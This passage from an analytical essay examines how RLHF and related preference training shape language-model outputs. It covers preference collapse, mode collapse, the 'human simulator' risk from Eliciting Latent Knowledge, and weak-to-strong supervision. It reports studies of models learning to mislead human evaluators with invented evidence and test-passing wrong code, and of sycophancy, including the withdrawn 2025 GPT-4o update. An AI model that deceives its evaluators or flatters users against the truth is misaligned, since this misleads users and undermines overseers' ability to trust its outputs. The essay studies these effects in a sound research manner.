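π(A) / π(B) = (π₀(A) / π₀(B)) · (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

so with β at 0.1, training raises the evaluators' odds to the tenth power. Slocum and colleagues prove this for both RLHF and DPO. If the starting model gives A and B equally often, A's share of the trained model's answers is as follows:

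| Evaluators who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.99% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

With no KL penalty, the ideal model always gives the answer with the highest reward, even if evaluators prefer it by only 51 to 49. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) pointed out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that maximising reward alone collapses a language model in this way.

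Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call it "preference collapse" when a model virtually ignores a minority preference. They observe that β = 1 reproduces the evaluators' split only if the starting model is equally likely to give either answer. Suppose 60% of evaluators prefer A, but the starting model gives A only 10% of the time. Training raises that to 14% with β at 1, and to 87% with β at 0.1. Lowering β weakens the starting model's bias but exaggerates the evaluators' majority, so no single value gets the split right for every prompt.

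Xiao and colleagues base their main argument for preference collapse on lopsided starting models rather than small values of β. They sampled pairs of answers from two open models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, and compared the probabilities of the two answers in each pair. One answer was usually far more probable than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more evenly spread. They suspect that length is responsible, because each extra token makes an exact string less probable. If so, the finding is weak evidence that the models' opinions are lopsided. A model can defend compatibilism in a huge number of ways, and the probability that it does so is the sum of the probabilities of all of them. A particular essay defending compatibilism may be far more probable than a particular essay attacking it, even if the model is equally likely to take either side.

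Enlarging a majority can be good or bad, depending on why evaluators disagree. Slocum and colleagues note that evaluators disagreed 37% of the time in HH-RLHF, a widely used preference dataset, and that much of this may be random error. If each evaluator has a 60% chance of spotting the better answer and their mistakes are independent, a model that gives the better answer 98% of the time does better than its evaluators. But if 60% choose the compatibilist essay because it looks respectable, training enlarges that preference by the same amount.

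Slocum and colleagues also argue that training will remove harmless variation, such as the choice between two synonyms. This is true only if evaluators prefer one option, but the preference can be slight. If 52% prefer one synonym, a model that started with no preference ends up using it 69% of the time when β is 0.1 and 99.97% of the time when β is 0.01. Training could therefore turn a barely measurable preference for a word into a verbal habit.

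Their geometry example is closer to the question of originality. Suppose 60% of the preferred solutions to a type of problem use classical constructions and 40% use coordinates, and a new problem can only be solved with coordinates. A model that keeps the 60/40 split will almost certainly try coordinates within ten attempts. If the split has become 98/2, a user could easily see fifty attempts that all use classical constructions.

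Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty for the loss of diversity, whereas Rafailov and colleagues say that it preserves diversity. The two claims are easier to reconcile if we split the penalty into two parts:

−β · KL(π ‖ π₀) = β · H(π) + β · average of log π₀(y | x)

H(π) is the entropy of the model's answers, which is higher when the probabilities are more evenly spread. The first term rewards variety, and the second rewards answers that were already probable under the starting model. Increasing β preserves the starting model's variety but not disagreement among evaluators, and it can't add variety without also pulling the model towards the starting model's most probable answers. Slocum and colleagues' alternative, Soft Preference Learning, gives the two terms separate weights, and Xiao and colleagues' preference matching removes the second term for natural-sounding answers.

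### When do unconventional answers become rarer?

So far, the answer that became more common was always the typical one or the one most evaluators preferred. A theorem by Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, gives the condition under which any given trait becomes more common. They developed it to study agreement with a user's false beliefs, and in their experiments sycophancy moved in the direction they predicted from the reward. But the theorem applies equally to the trait of departing from the accepted view.

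Let g be 1 for an answer that departs from the accepted view and 0 for any other answer. The average of g is then the share of unconventional answers. Let w = exp(r/β), the factor by which training reweights an answer. The solution multiplies each starting probability by w and divides by Z, which is the average of w over the starting model's answers. The share after training is therefore

average of (g · w) / Z

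where the average is again over the starting model's answers. Subtracting the original share gives

share after − share before = [average of (g · w) − (average of g) · (average of w)] / Z

The expression in square brackets is the covariance of g and w. It is positive if unconventional answers tend to have higher values of w, and negative if they tend to have lower ones. Z is always positive, so unconventional answers become more common exactly when being unconventional is positively correlated with exp(reward/β) under the starting model. (Shapira and colleagues write β for the inverse of the penalty's weight, so their formulas have β times the reward where these have the reward divided by β.)

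For a yes-or-no trait, the new share is

p · m₁ / (p · m₁ + (1 − p) · m₀)

where p is the old share, m₁ is the average of w among unconventional answers and m₀ is its average among conventional ones. Suppose 20% of the starting model's answers about free will are unconventional, and each gets a reward 0.2 lower than the conventional ones. Evaluators would then choose the conventional answer 55% of the time. With β at 0.1, m₁ is exp(−2), or about 0.135, times m₀. The share of unconventional answers falls from 20% to about 3%.

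If the unconventional answers instead get a reward 0.3 higher, so that evaluators choose them 57% of the time, then m₁ is exp(3), or about 20, times m₀, and their share rises to about 83%. Whether unconventional answers gain or lose share depends only on the reward, because the optimiser does not otherwise favour or penalise novelty. Someone who thinks training makes models conform therefore has to show that evaluators, or the reward models trained on their choices, give lower rewards to answers that depart from the accepted view.

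How far the share moves also depends on where it starts. If only one answer in a thousand is unconventional, the same advantage of 0.3 raises the share to about 2%, a twentyfold increase, but most users would still never see such an answer.

The average reward can be misleading too, because exponentiating gives great weight to the highest rewards. Suppose again that 20% of answers are unconventional and all conventional answers have the same reward. This time, nine in ten of the unconventional answers get a reward 0.28 lower than the conventional ones, but one in ten is excellent and gets a reward 0.5 higher. The average reward of the unconventional answers is still about 0.2 lower, and evaluators still choose the conventional answer in 55% of comparisons. But with β at 0.1, the share of unconventional answers rises to 79%, and nearly all of them are the excellent ones. With β at 1, the share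 of unconventional answers falls to about 17%.

So the same 55% preference for conventional answers can produce 3% unconventional answers or 79%. Shapira and colleagues prove that, in general, a few very high rewards can reverse the direction of change as optimisation gets stronger. For the typicality studies, we therefore can't predict what will happen to the best unconventional answers from a win rate averaged over all pairs. We would need to know how evaluators score those answers. If evaluators can't tell them from the bad ones and give all unconventional answers a reward 0.2 below the conventional ones, the share of unconventional answers is again 3%. And if a reward model mistakenly gives an absurd answer a very high score, training makes that answer common for the same reason.

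Developers can also use a reward model without reinforcement learning, by sampling N answers and keeping the one with the highest reward. This is called best-of-N sampling, and some developers train models to imitate the answers it selects. Shapira and colleagues derive a similar covariance rule for it, in which the rank of an answer's reward replaces the exponential of the reward, so the size of the difference in reward no longer matters. Suppose 20% of answers are unconventional and N = 4. If every unconventional answer scores slightly below every conventional one, an unconventional answer is kept only when all four samples are unconventional, which happens 0.16% of the time. If they all score slightly above, an unconventional answer is kept 59% of the time.

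### A target with a single peak

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that even perfect training can fail to produce a model that gives every good answer reasonably often. Under common settings, the ideal solution to the standard objective has only one peak, rather than giving high probability to all the high-reward answers. A better optimiser therefore wouldn't restore the variety.

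When the KL penalty is weak, training can turn small differences in reward into enormous differences in probability. With a penalty coefficient of β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, a reward difference of 0.1 makes one answer about 10⁴³ times as probable as another that was equally probable before training. Even if the rewards are exactly equal, the target distribution has one peak when the starting model strongly favours one of the answers, because training preserves the ratio between their probabilities.

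The second case is important for verifiable rewards, which give a bizarre valid proof the same score as a textbook one. If the starting model writes a thousand textbook proofs for every bizarre one, the ideal trained model does too, even with a lower β. Both kinds may become more common because training removes invalid proofs, but their ratio stays the same.

If the rewards differ, a low β can actually favour an unusual answer. GX-Chen and colleagues show that two answers end up equally probable when

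r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁) = β · (log π₀(y₁ | x) − log π₀(y₂ | x))

In one of their examples, the common answer has a reward of 0.75, and the rarer one, which starts out about one-seventh as probable, has a reward of 1. The trained model gives both answers equal probability when β is about 0.13, and it favors the common answer at higher values and the rarer, better one at lower values. So strengthening the penalty to protect diversity can also keep a conventional answer more probable than a better one. The paper's title sounds broader than this result, since the objective allows several peaks when the rewards and starting probabilities balance.

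### What happens in real training

All these results assume a reward model that matches the evaluators perfectly and an optimiser that reaches its target. GX-Chen and colleagues found that real training can produce less varied outputs than this ideal. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. Across various values of β and random seeds, all but one of the standard runs ended with the model producing only one number, usually 1, which the starting model had favoured.

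Equal rewards should have preserved any starting ratio. The runs that didn't settle on 1 are especially hard to reconcile with the ideal solution, which never reverses the order of two equally rewarded answers. Something in the training process must have contributed to the collapse.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation. They consider a simplified learner that has one adjustable number for each answer and climbs steadily towards higher average reward, with no KL penalty. For two answers with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the logarithm of p₁/p₂ grows at the rate

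p₁ · a₁ − p₂ · a₂

where a is the advantage, an answer's reward minus the model's current average reward. Suppose one correct answer has a probability of 30%, another has 20%, and the remaining half of the answers are wrong. Correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, so both correct answers have an advantage of 0.5. The rate is 0.5 · (0.3 − 0.2) = 0.05, which means that the first answer gains on the second even though they are equally good. Its lead then makes it gain faster.

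A KL penalty can prevent the collapse that Sinha and colleagues call inevitable, because it changes the objective and pulls the ratio back towards its starting value. Even without a penalty, the drift slows down because the advantage of the correct answers shrinks towards zero as the wrong answers disappear. Their account is still plausible when the penalty is weak. In a small grid world with four equally rewarded goals, they found that GRPO, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm, put most of its probability on one goal, despite an added bonus for exploration.

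A network may also be unable to represent the ideal distribution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers rewards that only distinguish valid answers from invalid ones. Ideally, training would remove the invalid answers and keep the starting model's relative probabilities for the valid ones. If the network can't do this exactly, a small β heavily penalizes any invalid answers that remain. Repeating a single valid answer avoids that penalty, and the paper predicts that training will move towards this solution. The prediction is qualitative, so we can't use it to estimate how much narrowing to expect.

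Stopping training early counters this amplification, at least for majority preferences. Developers often end training well before the model reaches the optimum, which leaves it closer to where it started, so a 60% preference may never become 98%. Xiao and colleagues point out that this reduces the bias without removing it, because the model is still moving towards a skewed target.

But stopping early can also hurt unusual answers that evaluators like. Sinha and colleagues' formula implies that rare answers rise slowly. With only two answers and a fixed difference in reward, a better answer that starts at 20% initially gains on its rival about 160 times as fast as one that starts at 0.1%. In practice, the model also has to sample the rare answer before anyone can reward it. An unusual argument could therefore win most of its comparisons and still almost never appear in the finished model's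 answers.

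## What happens when evaluators cannot check a new idea?

An unusual argument can win comparisons only if evaluators can see that it is good. The typicality studies looked at whether evaluators prefer familiar answers more than quality warrants. An evaluator without this bias can still push a model towards accepted views, because they can't tell a correct answer they can't follow from a wrong one.

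Suppose the accepted answer to some question is wrong, but nobody knows this yet. A model gives the accepted answer 80% of the time. Another 19% of its answers contain a new argument that fails, and the last 1% contain a new argument that succeeds. The evaluator scores each answer only by how likely it is to be right. In the evaluator's experience, accepted answers to questions like this are right 80% of the time and new arguments are right 5% of the time. The evaluator can't tell the good new arguments from the bad ones, so every new argument scores 0.05, while the accepted answer scores 0.8.

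With β at 0.1, the ideal solution makes every new argument about 1,800 times less likely relative to the accepted answer. The successful argument falls from one answer in 100 to about one in 145,000. A checker that scored the right answer 1 and everything else 0 would instead raise the successful argument's share from 1% to more than 99%.

If u is how good an answer really is, the reward from an unbiased evaluator is at best

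r(x, y) = average of u over all answers that look the same as y to the evaluator

New arguments that look alike get equal rewards, so training leaves the ratio in the example unchanged at 19 failures for every success. Lowering β makes successes and failures rarer by the same factor.

The accepted answer is more likely to be right, and over many such questions training raises the model's accuracy from 65% to 80%. The model becomes less accurate only on the questions where the accepted answer is wrong.

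Partly understanding a new argument may not help an evaluator much. To raise the probability that the argument works from 5% to 80%, the evaluator needs evidence that is 76 times as likely if the argument works as if it fails. A contractor with five minutes will rarely get such evidence from a philosophy essay, though a specialist with a month might.

### The human simulator

A capable model may have information that its evaluator lacks. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked whether training would make such a model report that information or what the evaluator would believe without it.

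Their example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, works out what will happen after a series of actions and what the camera will show. If a thief is going to swap the diamond for a fake and tamper with the camera, the predictor has to account for the tampering to get the picture right. Developers then add a reporter, which answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train it on answers from people who have seen the video.

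Two kinds of reporter could do well in this training. A "direct translator" would put the predictor's model of events into human terms. A "human simulator" would predict what a person watching the video would conclude and report that.

Suppose people label 1,000 cases and get 50 of them wrong. A perfect direct translator matches 950 of the labels and a perfect human simulator matches all 1,000, so training favours the simulator. If the developers keep only the cases that people certainly got right, both match every label. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious whether gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, would then find the translator or the simulator. They present the simulator as a possibility that a good training method has to rule out, not as a prediction.

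One proposed remedy was to reward reporters whose answers vary more. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes how this could fail. The reporter could use the predictor's internal state to pick at random among the situations that a person would consider consistent with the video. Its answers would then vary without giving any more information about the diamond. Similarly, a developer who rewarded only variety in a model's opinions might get a random choice among views that evaluators already consider possible.

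A language model answering a question about free will has no separate reporter, but its evaluators also judge its answers by what they believe. It has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, which gives it plenty of evidence for predicting those beliefs. But evaluators make up their minds after reading the answer, so a model can score well either by giving the view they already hold or by convincing them of another. The human simulator argument therefore gives as much reason to expect persuasion as conformity.

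### Approval without correctness

The best-known experiment on this problem is about persuasion. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small models on two tasks. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote code to solve an algorithmic problem.

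For reading, they tried two reward models, one trained on human judgments of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two models' answers. For programming, a program earned the reward by passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly check code with a few simple tests. Then 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage available, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program.

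After RLHF, people approved more answers in all three setups, although the share of correct answers barely rose:

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

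The last two columns cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training. In the reading task, the trained model's invented evidence was more convincing and its arguments contradicted themselves less often. In the programming task, its code became harder to read, and some wrong programs passed every test the students wrote.

Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on whether the answer was correct. Correctness rose, but approval rose only slightly or even fell. In the reading task, this training didn't improve the explanations, and evaluators often answered that they were unsure. This gap between correctness and approval is what one would expect if evaluators can reward only what they recognise, although the obstacle here was poor explanations rather than unfamiliar answers.

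Later work casts serious doubt on the main result. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models for the reading task never saw the story. The model being trained usually saw only the beginning, which in 86 to 88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. They reran the Chatbot Arena version with a newer model, Llama 3.1, gave it and the reward model the full story, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF. They didn't repeat the human study or the other two setups, but they found that the original code had also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

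The experiment is therefore poor evidence about ordinary RLHF, where evaluators can usually see what the question is about. It is more relevant to questions on which the reward carries almost no information about truth, because the bugs created that situation. Even then, accuracy did not always fall as the reward rose. It stayed close to chance when Chandna and colleagues reintroduced the missing-information problems but kept the newer model.

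### Weak supervisors and strong students

If evaluators' mistakes set a hard ceiling, a model trained on their judgments should never do better than they do. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI by putting a small language model in the evaluator's place. They trained the small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, mistakes included. Then they trained a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct labels, which gave the ceiling. They measured success as

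share of the gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

where each term is an accuracy. If the supervisor gets 60% right, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%, the student has recovered half the gap.

Students beat their supervisors on almost every task. On 22 standard language tasks, GPT-4 trained by a model of roughly GPT-2's ability typically recovered about half the gap. On chess puzzles, students of the weakest supervisors recovered almost nothing. Results were worst overall in reward modelling, the task closest to preference training. Students had to predict which of two ChatGPT answers people had preferred, and they usually recovered only about 10% of the gap.

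The students also copied some of their supervisors' mistakes, which Burns and colleagues explicitly connect to the human simulator. When the gap in ability was large, students' accuracy often rose and then fell during training on the weak labels. With unlimited labels, a student that imitated its supervisor perfectly would perform only at the supervisor's level. But larger students copied fewer of the mistakes than smaller ones. Adding a training term that rewarded students for confidence in their own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels, raised recovery on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap.

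These results are evidence against a hard limit set by the evaluators' own ability. But Burns and colleagues warn that human mistakes may be easier to imitate than a small model's, because a language model's training text contains a great deal about what people believe and very little about how a GPT-2-level model misclassifies sentences. They also suspected that errors are most likely to carry over to the trained model when they are systematic and easy to learn, and evaluators' preference for accepted views is systematic.

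Later work has mostly tried to explain when students surpass their supervisors. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves bounds that tie the student's errors to the supervisor's and recommends against training too long on weak labels. Other theories attribute the student's success to its greater capacity. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyses a case with no difference in capacity and no early stopping, focusing on scarce resources such as the number of labelled examples.

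*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) is more relevant here because it analyses reward models. It assumes that the strong model has already learned the relevant concepts from its original training data, so weak labels only have to elicit them. The strong model might then recognise a good argument that its evaluators missed if the argument resembles other good ones in that data. The theory gives less reason to expect this when an idea needs a new concept.

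*Trust Functions* (2026) describes a way to filter out the supervisor's mistakes. A small network uses the supervisor's internal states to predict which of its labels are correct. The student trains only on those labels and recovers nearly the whole gap. Nobody can read a human evaluator's internal states this way, so a developer would need some other sign of which human judgments to trust. Unfamiliar ideas make this harder. According to *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), a reward model that improves on its weak supervisor for one kind of preference may not do so for another.

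### New mathematics in 2026

When a program can check an answer, nobody has to rely on evaluators' impressions. For example, a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof written in the programming language Lean. By late 2026, models had produced many new results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, some with Lean proofs.

One is an algorithm for the minimum spanning tree problem, the problem of finding the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. Computer scientists had wanted an algorithm that makes no random choices and whose running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. They had come extremely close, but the last step had remained unsolved for decades. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song (2026) present such an algorithm in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. The computer scientist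 Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes their statement that OpenAI's 6.2 Astra generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention". The three researchers verified the work and then simplified it.

In December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture was that any space that can be continuously matched with the four-dimensional sphere can also be matched with it smoothly, without kinks in either direction. A single exception refutes this, and the Lean proof establishes one (GeekRadar, *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*, 2026). The accompanying papers also claim that infinitely many exceptions exist, but the Lean proof doesn't cover that, and specialists have only begun to examine the papers.

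Some of these results contradict what experts had assumed. Aaronson mentions that OpenAI and Anthropic had recently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are. Many other results in the field assume this conjecture is true. The methods can be unexpected too. In November both companies proved that VP and VNP, two classes of algebraic problems, are different. Researchers in Geometric Complexity Theory had been working on a closely related question, but both proofs took a more direct approach. By contrast, Morrison (2026) notes in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* that one of OpenAI's two routes to the exotic spheres follows a programme that Morrison had helped to develop.

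These results refute the strong claim that trained models can only restate known positions. If these models went through preference training, as other assistants do, the results also count against the claim that such training destroys the capacity for original work. They don't refute the claim that evaluators' judgments make models conventional on questions whose answers nobody can check. People had already posed all of these problems, so only the models' answers were original.

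### Was it the reward?

Checkable rewards may be the explanation, because they let good answers score well even when they're unconventional. In the worked example above, replacing an honest but uninformed evaluator with a checker increased the successful argument's share from one answer in 145,000 to almost every answer. But the developers haven't published experiments that isolate the effect of the reward, and OpenAI says only that the sphere papers came from an unnamed internal model. Checkable rewards can also narrow the range of answers a model gives, so they might increase or reduce originality.

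Larger models and better data could account for much of the progress. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) studied reinforcement learning with few examples, noisy rewards or rewards the model generated itself, across several model families and three kinds of reasoning. Success depended heavily on what the model had learned beforehand. The unsuccessful models often gave correct answers that their reasoning didn't support, even though their outputs stayed varied. Fixing this required supervised fine-tuning on explicit reasoning, and longer reinforcement learning was unlikely to help. If the same is true of frontier models, much of their mathematical ability comes from earlier stages of training, and the checkable reward brings it out.

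Repeated attempts are another explanation. Suppose a model finds a valid new proof once in 1,000 tries. With 5,000 tries and a checker to pick out the valid proofs, it succeeds more than 99% of the time. Even a model that preference training had made quite conventional could solve open problems this way, as long as its success rate per try hadn't fallen too close to zero. Khanna and colleagues ran Astra at high effort settings, which give a model more computation for each problem, and then checked its output themselves.

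A checker can therefore improve results both as a reward in training and later as a filter on finished answers. To separate these effects, researchers could train one copy of a model on a proof checker's results and another on evaluators' ratings of the same proofs. They would then give both copies the same number of attempts at new problems and use a checker to count the successes. If the copies did equally well, the reward would matter less than the filter.

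### Fields without a checker

Physicists cannot run decisive experiments to test theories of quantum gravity, which attempt to unite quantum theory with Einstein's theory of gravity. In November 2026 a Stanford physicist posted a paper in which he or she claimed to have such a theory and credited GPT-6 Astra in the acknowledgements. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman shared it. In *Has AI come for quantum gravity?*, Oppenheim (2026) judged that the paper solved none of the big problems that had stalled its approach in the 1980s, and that it sidestepped a few and assumed away or left out the rest.

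We would expect this if models return to established programmes and produce work that looks convincing where nobody can check it quickly. But the evidence is a single paper, and its human author may have chosen the approach. Oppenheim also works on a rival theory of gravity, and thinks this one has the wrong starting point. Even without a checker, an expert found the faults within a day or two.

Philosophy and policy don't seem to have any comparable list of new results from models. This is weaker evidence of conformity than it looks, because there would be no list whether models had produced no good new arguments about free will or several that philosophers hadn't recognised. Mathematicians can accept a new theorem proved in Lean before most of them understand it, while a new philosophical argument has to persuade the people whose views it challenges. Even mathematicians now regard an unchecked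 proof with some suspicion. Morrison joked that the route without a Lean proof might be nonsense, despite having helped to invent the method.

Fields like these allow partial checks. Forecasters can score a prediction about a policy once the result is in, although this may take years and many other things will have changed by then. A proof checker could confirm that the conclusion of the argument against compatibilism follows from its premises. It couldn't settle whether the premises are true or whether "control" means the same thing in each, which is what most of the dispute is about.

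## Do models follow the user, the majority or the experts?

An evaluator who can't check an argument can still see whether it agrees with the person who asked. Suppose a user writes that vaccines cause autism and asks what the model thinks. Suppose also that the starting model agrees in 5% of its answers, and that agreeing raises the reward by 0.2, enough to win 55% of comparisons. With β at 0.1, the ideal solution raises the share of agreeing answers to 28%. If another user writes that vaccines don't cause autism, and the starting model agrees 95% of the time, the same reward raises agreement to 99.3%. A slight preference for agreement therefore moves the model towards the user's view, whether or not experts share it.

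### Do evaluators reward agreement?

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) provided the best-known early evidence that models follow the user. The researchers had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs. They then used these features to predict which answer people had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, though not always the best. But no feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and people also favoured truthful answers.

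They also tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train its assistant Claude 2, with 266 common misconceptions. For each, they generated 4,096 answers endorsing it and kept the one that another reward model scored as most persuasive. The Claude 2 reward model scored this sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the user's mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. These workers were not the users who held the misconceptions, so they may have erred because they couldn't recognise a well-argued falsehood, rather than because they wanted the model to agree.

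Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects. In one test, Sharma and colleagues measured how often the model went along with a user who attributed a famous poem to the wrong poet. The model did so more often as reinforcement learning progressed, but less often under best-of-N sampling. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training stages must have contributed.

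*From Preference Data to Personalization* scored how strongly each answer validated what the user had said, in three datasets of human preferences:

| Dataset | Preferred answer more validating | Equal | Preferred answer less validating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, evaluators preferred the more validating answer about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and about 52% in Community Alignment. Training can greatly amplify a 59% preference. Evaluators should prefer the validating answer when the user is right, which is often, so the cases where the user is wrong are more informative. On mistaken claims about morals or relationships, evaluators in Chatbot Arena chose the more validating answer 23.4 percentage points more often than the less validating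 one. The gap was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that such differences might arise because people who judge answers to their own questions may share the mistake in the question, and so prefer an answer that repeats it. Chatbot Arena's voters do judge answers to their own questions, but the datasets also differ in their prompts and instructions, so comparing them doesn't test the idea properly.

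Shapira and colleagues tested how reward models treat mistaken users by adding a false belief to factual questions, for example by having the user suggest a wrong answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. Best-of-N sampling from an ordinary model made sycophancy more common on those prompts, increasingly so as N grew, and rarer on the rest.

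The reward favoured correction on most prompts, but a model trained with RLHF was still more sycophantic across the whole set than the SFT model it came from. The number of prompts that favour correction doesn't determine the net effect, because a few prompts with large reward gaps can outweigh many with small ones.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

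The update added a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. But the standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, so the company released it.

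This is the clearest case of rewarding user approval making a deployed model more likely to side with the user. It is also evidence that a different reward had been counteracting this effect, so we can't assume that all preference training encourages agreement. OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial on its own. It called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that removed the changes one at a time.

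OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that no single default could suit them all. A model that agrees with each user avoids this problem, at least in its ratings.

Developers can produce a similar effect with an AI judge if they describe a virtue badly. For *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Claude Opus wrote grading criteria for 20 values that the researchers had picked as likely to encourage sycophancy. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Small models trained on such criteria agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for models trained on the opposite criteria. The gap was in the same direction for all 20 values, but it is modest given how the researchers chose them. With 20 randomly chosen values, the direction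 varied.

### PRISM-X: more sycophantic, barely less opinionated

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested preference training on some of the people who had supplied the preferences. For a dataset called PRISM, 1,500 people from 75 countries had rated answers from 21 language models in 2023. Two years later, the researchers brought back 530 of them, from 52 countries.

They started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an assistant that Meta had already trained on preferences, and made two new versions. They trained one with ordinary DPO on everyone's pooled ratings, and the other with a form of DPO that also learns a short numerical code for each person. The model receives this code along with that person's prompts. They compared both versions with the unmodified Llama and with Llama models that received a written description of the user.

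Each participant talked to all four models side by side, without knowing which was which. They did this once about anything they liked, once about their values, once about something controversial and once about their emotional wellbeing. When they chose among the four opening answers, they picked the personalised model 31.8% of the time, the pooled model 28.5%, the unmodified model 22.0% and the model with the written description 17.7%. Most of the gain over the unmodified model came from training on the pooled preferences, and adapting to the individual added only 3.3 percentage points.

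GPT-5.4 then scored the models' answers on four traits, each from 1 to 10. Relationship-seeking means acting like a friend instead of a tool, and opinionatedness means committing to clear positions instead of hedging. The last column gives the change in a participant's rating of a conversation, out of 100, for each extra point on a trait, with length and the other traits held constant:

| Trait | Change with preference fine-tuning | Change in rating per extra point |
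| --- | --- | --- |
| Sycophancy | +0.50 | +2.25 |
| Relationship-seeking | +0.63 | +1.11 |
| Specificity | +0.46 | +4.88 |
| Opinionatedness | −0.11 | no detectable effect |

Opinionatedness fell by only about a ninth of a point on average. The fall is unlikely to be due to chance in a study this large, but no user would notice it. Sycophancy rose by more than four times as much, though still only half a point. By these estimates, that rise would add about 1.1 points to a rating, while participants rated the two fine-tuned models 4.3 and 5.8 points above the unmodified one.

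More opinionated conversations did not receive lower ratings. When participants ranked the four models, each extra point of opinionatedness raised a model's odds of coming first by about 7%. This is evidence against the idea that evaluators dislike firm opinions. It doesn't show how they react to unusual opinions, because a model can defend the accepted view just as firmly.

The experiment also measures only the effect of extra preference training on a model that has already had some. The fine-tuned models wrote longer answers, and longer answers tended to score higher on sycophancy, so length may explain part of the half-point difference.

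### Following the user without more training

A model can also adapt to a user during a conversation, with no change to its weights. *From Preference Data to Personalization* tested 14 models on messages written to make them agree when they shouldn't. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 percentage points, while a profile of somebody else made little difference. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, so developers can evidently make models that a user's profile hardly affects. The users were synthetic and the messages were a stress test, so the figures don't measure how often real users get such answers.

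### Whose majority?

If training taught models to repeat what most people think, their answers to opinion polls should resemble the public's. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared nine models with Americans on 1,498 questions from the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation. They measured the match on each question as

1 − W / (N − 1)

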